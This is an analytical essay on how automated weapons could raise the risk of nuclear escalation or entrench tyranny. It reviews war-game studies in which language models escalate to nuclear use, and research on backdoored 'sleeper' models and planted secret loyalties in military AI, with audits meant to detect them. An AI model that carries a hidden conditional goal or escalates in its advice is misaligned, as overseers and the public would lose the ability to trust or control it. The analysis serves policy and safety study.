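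This conflict may be narrower than Aguirre suggests. A weapon can vary its route and timing while still obeying a fixed rule about when it may fire, much as soldiers do under rules of engagement. Enemies exploit those rules too, but armies keep them because an unwanted war would be worse. Armies might not keep them if waiting for permission to fire could mean losing a whole fleet in seconds.

Speed can also discourage attacks. Bogosian argues that a surprise attack is less tempting when the defender's weapons can respond at once. He expects brief fights between machines to lead to war about as rarely as sudden stock-market crashes lead to recessions. But the two cases differ in an important way, because a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, while no authority can make two navies stop fighting.

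The record of fast automated weapons is only partly reassuring. None of the automatic anti-missile guns on warships has started a war, and Bogosian counts two accidental deaths caused by the American version, Phalanx. But these guns are defensive and rarely operate near an enemy's guns, so their record is weak evidence about offensive machines facing each other in a crisis.

### Lost machines and lost soldiers

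Bogosian's main answer to the fear of escalation is that losing machines provokes a country less than losing soldiers does. President Trump's response to Iran in June 2019 supports this. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, Trump approved air strikes but then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it much harder to hold back if Iran had killed a crew.

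However, Iran may have been more willing to shoot because nobody was on board. If governments come to see machines as fair targets, they will attack machines more often, and each attack is another chance for someone to misjudge. If clashes between great powers became three times as frequent, automation would reduce the overall risk of war only if each clash became less than a third as likely to grow into one. There is no good data on how much automation would change either the frequency of clashes or their likelihood of escalating.

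Bogosian's answer also applies only when the losses are limited to machines. A swarm that attacks an air base kills mechanics, and an autonomous submarine that sinks a crewed ship kills the crew. Even if none of its soldiers died, a country that lost most of its autonomous fleet in an hour might be unable to defend itself by conventional means, so its leaders might threaten to use nuclear weapons.

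### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear command, control and communications covers everything a state needs to launch its nuclear weapons on a valid order and prevent any other launch. It includes satellites, radars, communication links and the weapons themselves, as well as the people who interpret warnings and carry out orders.

Maas and colleagues distinguish several ways a conflict could become nuclear. Escalation is intentional if a government knowingly attacks because it sees an advantage. It is inadvertent if leaders act on wrong information, and accidental if a launch results from human and machine failures without a properly informed decision. They also describe catalytic escalation, in which a third party's interference with one country's nuclear command causes a war between that country and another. They then set out six ways in which AI could contribute:

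1. A state could let software authorise a launch, or choose targets after a launch order without human supervision. A false alarm could then lead to an attack that no person had properly considered.
2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. Belief in a rival's AI could have the same effect, even if the rival's systems didn't work or weren't in use.
3. AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as the electricity grid, an intelligence database or the vehicles that carry warheads.
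4. Disinformation made with AI could cause leaders to misread a crisis. A third party could spread it deliberately to start a war between its enemies.
5. AI could make cyberattacks on nuclear command more precise and larger in scale. The victim might blame the wrong country, or mistake an attack on conventional forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear ones.
6. Autonomous drones could find and follow a rival's nuclear weapons, which would make a first strike more attractive. States racing for such an advantage might also put unsafe systems into service.

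Automated nuclear launch is the most alarming item on the list but probably the least likely in the near future. The Soviet Union came close to it in the late Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on in a crisis, Perimeter would launch the Soviet arsenal if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. The process was largely automatic, though a few human operators remained involved. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior defence officials have said that a human will always take part in nuclear decisions. In 2023 Maas and colleagues saw little sign that China was pursuing automated launch either. Current machine learning may also be poorly suited to choosing nuclear targets, because there are too few reliable training images of targets such as mobile missile launchers.

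A state might still want such a system because it could make the state's threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

Leaving the decision to a human offers little protection if that person simply accepts what the machine recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because he didn't trust the new system. An officer whose software had combined dozens of sources and reported an attack with 98% confidence would have less reason to doubt it. Better software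 could also prevent false alarms, so it might reduce the risk overall. But Maas and colleagues warn that adding automatic safeguards can sometimes increase the risk of accidents, because people find a more complex system harder to understand and may trust it too much.

Using autonomous vessels to track submarines could make nuclear war more likely even if every machine works as intended. Submarines preserve a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. If cheap autonomous vessels could follow them, their owner may start to fear losing them all at once, which would give it a reason to launch first in a crisis. Its rival, anticipating this, would have a reason to attack even sooner. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy nearly every submarine at almost the same moment, which is much harder than following one. But a nervous government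 might act before it could check whether its rival was able to do this.

The risk also varies by country. Some of China's nuclear forces share missiles and other equipment with its conventional forces, so an attack aimed at the conventional forces could look like an attack on the nuclear ones. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons only on submarines, and the systems that command them don't support conventional operations, so this mistake is less likely there.

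### How small an added risk would matter

The strongest argument for automation is that it could save soldiers' lives, so any estimate of its effect on war has to count them. Bogosian suggests a test for wars that stay conventional. If civilians make up a share *c* of all war deaths and machines replace every soldier, only the civilian deaths remain, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than 1/*c* times as frequent. If half of the dead are civilians, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent for total deaths to rise.

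The result depends heavily on the civilian share of deaths. Bogosian's figures are 8% to 17% for the 1991 Gulf War, not counting later deaths from damage to public health, and 73% to 84% for the Kosovo War. Wars would have to become about six to twelve times as frequent at the Gulf War's share, but only 20% to 40% more frequent at Kosovo's. The test also assumes that machines kill as many civilians in each war as soldiers would, and that an enemy with no soldiers left to kill doesn't start attacking civilians instead.

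None of this counts the chance that a conventional war becomes nuclear. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* takes estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the probability of a nuclear war between global powers over the next few decades, and assumes that it would kill one to seven billion people in the first year. Aguirre then asks what happens if automation raises the probability by a tenth of its starting value:

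Low: 0.5% × 0.1 × 1 billion = 500,000 expected deaths

High: 20% × 0.1 × 7 billion = 140 million expected deaths

He rounds the high figure to 150 million. Bogosian points out that the low figure comes from multiplying the two lowest estimates, and the high figure from multiplying the two highest. With middle values of 10% and four billion deaths, the expected death toll is 40 million.

Against this he sets the lives that automation might save. When he wrote, about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts that involved at least one state. If automation reduced these deaths by a quarter, then over thirty years it would save:

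87,000 × 0.25 × 30 = 652,500 lives

That is slightly more than Aguirre's lowest figure for expected deaths, but only about a sixtieth of the middle one. Bogosian accepts that the saving he estimates would not make up for a 10% rise in the probability of nuclear war, although he thinks 10% is too pessimistic.

The break-even point is the rise in probability at which the expected nuclear deaths equal the lives saved:

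rise in probability = lives saved ÷ deaths in a nuclear war

If a nuclear war would kill seven billion people, raising its probability by about 0.01 percentage points would cancel the benefit of saving 652,500 lives. If it would kill one billion, the increase would have to be about 0.07 points. For example, if the probability of nuclear war over thirty years is 10% without automation, an increase to 10.07% would cancel the benefit even at the lower death toll.

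The table shows how other assumptions change this. The second row doubles the yearly deaths, because 87,000 looks low since the war in Ukraine. The third assumes that automation prevents all 87,000 of the original yearly deaths. The last column uses a much smaller nuclear war, because people disagree about how many would die. All the figures in the table are calculated.

| Assumption | Lives saved in 30 years | Break-even rise, war kills 7 billion | War kills 1 billion | War kills 100 million |
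|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogosian's figures | 650,000 | 0.01 points | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
| Twice as many yearly war deaths | 1.3 million | 0.02 points | 0.13 points | 1.3 points |
| Automation prevents all 87,000 yearly deaths | 2.6 million | 0.04 points | 0.26 points | 2.6 points |

If a nuclear war would kill a billion people or more, even ending all other war deaths would not make up for an increase of 0.3 percentage points in its probability. In the same exchange, Bogosian came to agree that the risk of escalation to nuclear war matters much more than some of the weapons' direct effects.

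By the same calculation, automation would save another 650,000 lives or more if it lowered the probability of nuclear war by 0.07 points. The arithmetic is a good reason to study automation's effect on nuclear war before its effect on soldiers' lives, but the case against automation still depends on whether the mechanisms described above are real and how strong they are.

### Language models in simulated crises

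Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they test language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in simulated ones. These studies are mainly relevant to decision-support systems, and much less to autonomous boats or drones.

Two 2024 studies tested AI models in war games, though the models they used are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts among invented countries, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. This comparison is particularly useful because the policy question is whether a model would give worse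 advice than the people it replaces.

Payne tested newer models in early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model received notice of the accident.

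The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each model has 14 results, because it played 12 games against its rivals and both sides of a game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
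| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but signaling is a much lower level of escalation than using the weapons. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the accident rule made its choice more violent, though the actions it had chosen were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position.

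GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed sharply with time pressure. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but did so in every game that had one. In one game, it had often acted with restraint over 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted a conventional attack on the next turn. But GPT-5.2 chose a large tactical nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, the result raises the worry that a model's calm behaviour in ordinary tests may not continue in a crisis.

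These games probably exaggerate how readily the models would recommend nuclear weapons in other settings. Each game had a winner, so a model could have treated nuclear use as a way to win. The profile of one of the two leaders described him as tolerant of risk. The accidents in the games only made the conflict more violent, whereas real malfunctions can also stop a weapon from firing.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and sometimes the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended threatening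 nuclear force far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because Payne's percentages are for whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28). That is still well below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from playing against an opponent that also escalates and from having a game to win.

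Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since nuclear powers have different policies, and a quarter of the explanations that the researchers read for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The variation between identical runs is harder to defend. A staff officer who asks once can't tell that the model might recommend the opposite if asked again, and an officer prone to automation bias may not think to check.

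Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to the same scenarios, so their study can't show whether the models are more dangerous than human advisers. It also doesn't measure how much a model's advice would influence a leader. The simulations are good evidence that language models are unreliable advisers in a nuclear crisis, but much weaker evidence that using them would make a war more likely, since a leader might ignore the advice or get equally bad advice from people.

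### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some form of this commitment.

The commitment addresses automated launch, the first of Maas and colleagues' six pathways, but leaves the other five largely unaddressed. A president who personally orders a launch because of a faulty AI warning would still meet the commitment's requirement for human control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, welcomed the US-China agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related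 systems.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) explains that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, but that American officials had announced plans for a channel to report AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to keep talking about advanced AI, which American officials call "super intelligence". The next exchange is due by November at the latest, according to official accounts quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

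The channel still needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

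Experts in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries want stronger commitments. According to The Straits Times, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different levels of automation. Neither government has officially endorsed these proposals.

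A hotline couldn't stop two automated fleets from destroying each other in seconds, but it could help in the following hours, when each government has to decide whether the first shot was deliberate and whether to send crewed ships or put its nuclear forces on alert. That help matters more now that older arrangements have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House still thinks governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons.

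## The case that automated armies could make tyranny permanent

An automated army could do lasting damage by keeping one government in power, whereas nuclear wars and drone attacks would be catastrophes because of how many people they killed. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe however few people it killed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes one version, an "unrecoverable dystopia" that a small group enforces on everyone else. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies this idea to totalitarian regimes. Such a regime would probably also kill many people. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, the totalitarian states of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million.

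Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to shoot. Machines that obey whoever commands them would remove that check. The ruler would still grow old and die, and foreign rivals might still win a war or show people a better way to live. But if a regime also solved the problem of succession and had no foreign rivals left, it is hard to see what would end it.

This argument combines the claims that automation makes power easier to seize, that it makes power easier to keep, and that the result could be worldwide and permanent. These claims need different evidence. The long record of coups and uprisings in single countries is relevant to the first two, but nobody has ever ruled the world, so there is no comparable record for the third.

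### When soldiers refuse

The fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines shows how refusal works. In February 1986 Marcos claimed victory in an election that his opponents said he had stolen. On the 22nd his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with him and occupied two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. The Catholic archbishop asked people over the radio to protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands filled the avenue outside.

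The next day a column of marines with armoured vehicles reached the crowd. Their commander, Artemio Tadiar, turned back instead of driving through it. On the 24th a helicopter squadron landed inside the rebel camp and changed sides. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had artillery trained on the same camp and orders to fire. He told his superiors that he was still positioning the guns, and he never fired. Marcos went into exile on the 25th.

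Balbas stalled rather than openly disobeying, which is much safer for an officer who doesn't yet know who will win. Nobody could stall this way with a machine that reports its own position and readiness. The soldiers were only part of the reason Marcos fell, though. The United States had been his most important backer, and a senator close to President Reagan told Marcos it was time to go.

Larger studies suggest that the case is typical. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They also found nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. That figure is almost certainly a ratio of odds, not probabilities, since a probability can rise 46-fold only if it starts at about 2% or less. It also overstates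 the effect of defections, because soldiers tend to leave a government that is already losing. Even a much smaller effect would make defection one of the most important events in an uprising.

Soldiers often obey orders to attack civilians. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese armies ordered into Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Bogosian notes that the perpetrators of history's worst mass killings rarely seem to have objected. He adds that machines would not rape, or murder out of revenge. He is probably right that automation would change little where a state already has enough willing killers, but it matters when a ruler can't find enough of them, as Marcos couldn't.

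Machines running the same program would also either all refuse an order or all obey it. Suppose an order to fire goes to 100 officers, each with a 3% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If the order goes to 100 machines running a single program with a 3% chance of refusing, the chance remains 3%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and one refusal may not be enough, as Xu's wasn't. Even so, a fully automated army might replace the many separate chances for a ruler's order to fail with just one.

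### Seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), gives the most detailed account of how AI could help a small group take over a country. It describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty that would stay hidden until it was useful. Or a few people, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

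A coup that relies on military robots wouldn't require a fully automated army. Davidson and his co-authors point out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army was unwilling to fight them. Coups are risky because nobody knows in advance which units will join. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. A plotter with a brigade of machines would know that the brigade wouldn't change sides. He would still have to worry about the human units, which might be more willing to shoot at robots than at their fellow soldiers.

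None of this is direct evidence about AI. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the coup scenario convincing but notes that there is little empirical work on it. The best evidence on secret loyalties comes from language models. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models that wrote safe computer code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. So developers can hide a conditional instruction in a model. Hiding one in an army's control software without its testers noticing would be much harder, and there is no public case of anyone doing it.

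The historical record is also weaker evidence about rich democracies than about other countries. Most of the coups that Powell and Thyne counted happened in poor or unstable states, where the army was already a political force. In the United States or Europe, an elected leader who uses emergency powers and a loyal automated force to stay in office is a more plausible danger than a colonel who surrounds the parliament.

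### Keeping power

The evidence that automation would help a ruler stay in power is stronger, because so many rulers are overthrown by people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, and foreign intervention 16. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and 20 were assassinated.

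A dictator with dependable machines would therefore have less to fear from his own soldiers, who have been the main danger. But he would have to trust whoever maintains the software. An engineer who can push an update to every weapon in the country has more power than any general, and the ruler may not understand the update. The secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe threaten dictators too.

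Bogosian gives several reasons for doubting that autonomous weapons would make rebellion much harder. One is that rebels can get the technology too, and have usually avoided head-on fights with better-armed governments. Insurgents can buy and modify cheap civilian drones, which supports his view. But elsewhere he argues that terrorists are unlikely to get military targeting software, because insurgents don't seem to pirate foreign armies' software. If that is true of terrorists, it should be true of most rebels. And unarmed protesters, who have succeeded more often than armed rebels in Stephan and Chenoweth's data, wouldn't gain much from drones.

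Bogosian also relies on Lyall and Wilson's finding that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents. Troops in armoured vehicles have less contact with local people, so they learn less about who the insurgents are, and they cause more resentment. He expects robots to have the same problem, so autocrats who overuse them could weaken themselves. This is his best reply, but it depends on governments still needing people to inform on their neighbours. A state that reads everyone's messages and tracks their phones gets that information without informants. Lyall and Wilson's data can't show whether surveillance of this kind is a good enough substitute, because it didn't exist for most of the two centuries they studied.

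Another reply is that an automated army has fewer people to reassign. A government can send the crew of an anti-aircraft gun to guard the palace, but it can't send the automatic gun that replaced them. This is true of specialised weapons, but it wouldn't be true of armed robots or drones that can patrol a street.

Bogosian also suggests that rebels facing machines might switch to peaceful protest, which works better than armed revolt. But it works better partly because soldiers are reluctant to shoot peaceful people. If machines replace those soldiers, there is no reason to expect protest to succeed as often as it has.

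Bogosian concedes that machines built to obey a leader could have prevented what happened in the recent revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, where soldiers broke with the government. In 2017 he thought the problem was too speculative to plan around. He later accepted a small but serious risk of severe autocracy, and wrote that people concerned about AI weapons should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle. In reply to a critic, he also granted that liberal states would be less likely to use the weapons against their own people, so the weapons would mainly make bad regimes more stable.

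He still isn't sure that making rebellion harder is bad overall, since many rebellions make life worse. Sudan's recent history partly supports his doubt. The officers who removed its president in 2019 seized power for themselves in 2021, and two years later the country was in a civil war. But someone can doubt that the average rebellion helps and still worry about governments that no rebellion can remove, because people who never rebel still benefit if their rulers think they might.

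#### Losing power without a coup

Citizens could also lose influence over their government slowly, without anyone planning it. Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human influence over the economy, culture and the state could erode to the point of existential catastrophe, even if AI improves only incrementally and no AI system is hostile. States have looked after their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, and machines do the fighting, a government could ignore its citizens and lose little. Each step toward this might be legal and even popular, since few voters object to keeping soldiers out of danger.

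Oil states offer a partial test of the theory, since their governments can live on oil money instead of taxes. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed this after following countries over longer periods, and Norway is an obvious exception. So the best historical comparison gives the theory some support, but it doesn't suggest that governments inevitably turn on people whose money they don't need.

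*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and co-authors' scenario and Kasirzadeh's, and points out that such accounts assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a weakness, because mass unemployment, sabotage or fights over who owns the machines could stall AI long before an army was fully automated. It matters less if armies automate early, since a government that already has obedient machines can put down the unrest that would otherwise slow technological progress.

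### From decades to forever

The evidence about single states supports the claim that automation could help some dictators take power and many keep it longer. The idea that a tyranny could spread to the whole world and then never end is conjecture, though some of it is carefully reasoned.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known treatment of the question, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a preview on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked whether this pattern was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

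Caplan argues that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends on succession, and that foreign rivals make succession harder. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones must let its future leaders learn from abroad or fall behind. But people who have seen how others live tend to lose faith in the system. Without free rivals, the regime could keep its next leaders ignorant. Caplan therefore thinks the greatest dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

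North Korea doesn't fit this theory well. The Kim family has handed over power twice since 1948, next door to a much richer and freer country, and its state has lasted longer than the Soviet Union did. It survived partly by accepting poverty and relying on China, so it isn't a model for ruling the world. But it suggests that a sufficiently closed regime can survive succession without new technology.

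#### What permanence would require

A simple model shows how far a longer-lasting regime is from a permanent one. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. All the figures in the table come from this formula.

| Yearly chance of falling | Half of such regimes are gone after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
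|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

Svolik's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much longer an automated army could keep a regime in power. Suppose a regime starts with a 2% yearly risk of falling, and the machines completely prevent coups, uprisings and resignations under public pressure. That leaves assassination and foreign intervention, which account for 36 of his 303 cases, or about 12%. The yearly risk would fall to about 0.24%. Half of such regimes would be gone after about 290 years, and about 9% would last a thousand.

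This calculation favors the argument by ignoring that no army will prevent every coup, though it also leaves out that a world regime would have no foreign enemies to intervene. Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes, and left out those who died naturally in office. Even with nearly everything that has brought dictators down removed, a typical regime in this calculation lasts a few centuries. That would be a horror for everyone who lived under it, but not an existential catastrophe if humanity then recovered.

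To last indefinitely, a regime has to keep its yearly risk of collapse close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), explains how that might be done. The argument depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do. Human institutions drift because their members die and new members want different things, but digital minds needn't age. A regime could store an exact record of what its founders wanted, keep many copies, and regularly check the systems in charge against it to correct any drift. The paper concludes that institutions built this way could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

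Using AI to enforce a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death would solve succession far more thoroughly than passing power to an heir. But it requires AI that reliably does what it is told, or the AI may end up ruling in its own interest. It also requires an institution strong enough to defeat any outside threat. Finnveden and co-authors mainly argue that lock-in would be technically possible, which doesn't make it likely. The armed drones now on the market don't bring it much closer, because a country could fully automate its army and still not know how to preserve a ruler's aims for a thousand years.

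#### One regime or several

A regime would also have to become worldwide, or at least outlast every free country. The most obvious route is conquest, but a nuclear-armed state about to lose everything would have a reason to use its weapons. A government would need a very large lead in AI to disarm its rivals first. Alternatively, several tyrannies could survive while no free state does. Caplan's mechanism depends on the existence of freer rivals, so a world divided among three dictatorships might be nearly as stable as a world with one, although the three could still destroy one another.

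Caplan also worries that fear of global catastrophes could lead people to accept a world government, which then turns totalitarian. 80,000 Hours notes the same risk in international bodies set up to monitor dangerous technologies. This is a fair warning about the most ambitious proposals, but it hardly applies to a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the parties would keep their own armies and could leave. A reader of Caplan's preview argued that a world government would be harder to corrupt in one respect, since a would-be despot couldn't use a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. That is only mildly comforting, because governments have always been able to find enemies at home.

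Quoting his chapter on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years and then lasts at least another thousand at 5%. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, also gave conditional estimates: 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall 5% would imply a chance of about one in five that the world ends up with a single government:

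0.25 × *q* + 0.001 × (1 − *q*) = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.2

Nearly all of his risk therefore comes from political unification. He was also thinking more about biology than computers, including drugs, genetic screening for obedience and treatments to greatly extend a dictator's life. He admitted that the 5% was a guess and told readers not to lose sleep over it, and it isn't evidence about automated armies. 80,000 Hours doesn't think a lasting totalitarian regime is particularly likely either, because its founders would face serious technical problems and resistance from their own citizens and the rest of the world.

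### Building refusal into the machines

If the danger is that machines don't refuse orders, engineers could try to make them do so. Bogosian favours a rule that autonomous weapons must never target their own country's people, even when ordered to. The rule is attractive because it is simple and because, built into the software, it would stop every machine at once instead of depending on one colonel's conscience.

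A rule that automated weapons must never attack their own country's citizens would be hard to make work. A drone can't tell a citizen from a foreigner by looking, so the rule would have to depend on location. It would then fail against a real invasion unless someone could switch it off, and that someone is the person the rule is meant to restrain. A more flexible rule, that weapons should refuse unlawful orders, requires software to judge the law in the middle of a constitutional crisis, when even the courts may disagree. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law first so that the orders are lawful.

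Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose dividing control instead, so that no single person can redirect military AI or rewrite its instructions. Large human armies already divide control, though not by design. A change to the software might need approval from the armed forces, a court and a committee of the legislature, with engineers from competing teams checking the result. Technical locks would have to enforce these approvals, because anyone planning a coup would ignore rules that were only procedural.

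Inspectors would also need to look for secret loyalties. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. Audits can therefore work, at least on a model of that size with an objective planted for an exercise. An inspector who sees only what the army chooses to show would be in the fourth team's position.

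All of this assumes a government that wants to be restrained. A dictatorship won't build weapons that refuse to obey it. Foreign sellers might restrain the countries that buy from them, by insisting on limits or by stopping updates, but this wouldn't affect countries that make their own weapons.

#### Laws, contracts and the Anthropic dispute

The law already limits how governments use soldiers at home. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing domestic law, although the Insurrection Act gives the president broad exceptions. American soldiers also have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. That duty gives a legal basis for refusals like the one that saved Manila, but it is not obvious what it would mean for a machine. A court can order a general to withdraw his troops, but it relies on the general to comply or on a stronger force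 to make him.

In early 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, tested whether private companies could supply the missing limits. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, though its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's restrictions on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued the government.

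The two sides' stated positions on what the army should do were almost the same, but they disagreed about who gets to decide, and each had a point. It is odd to rely on a private company for a constitutional safeguard, since nobody elected it and it can change its policy. But the Pentagon was asking the public to rely on laws that mostly predate the technology. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

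He opposed mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI isn't reliable enough, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He did mention the judgment that professional troops exercise, which comes close to the argument about refusal. But an objection based on reliability gets weaker as the models improve, which is also when a ruler could most easily do without soldiers.

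The government also had other suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. According to the terms it published, its systems may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and by June the president had set a deadline for revising it. A limit that the army can rewrite won't restrain commanders who want to misuse the army. Congress could turn these limits into law. A president who wanted to exceed them would then at least have to break the law openly, while there are still human soldiers who might object.

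## The case that automated armies make an AI takeover easier

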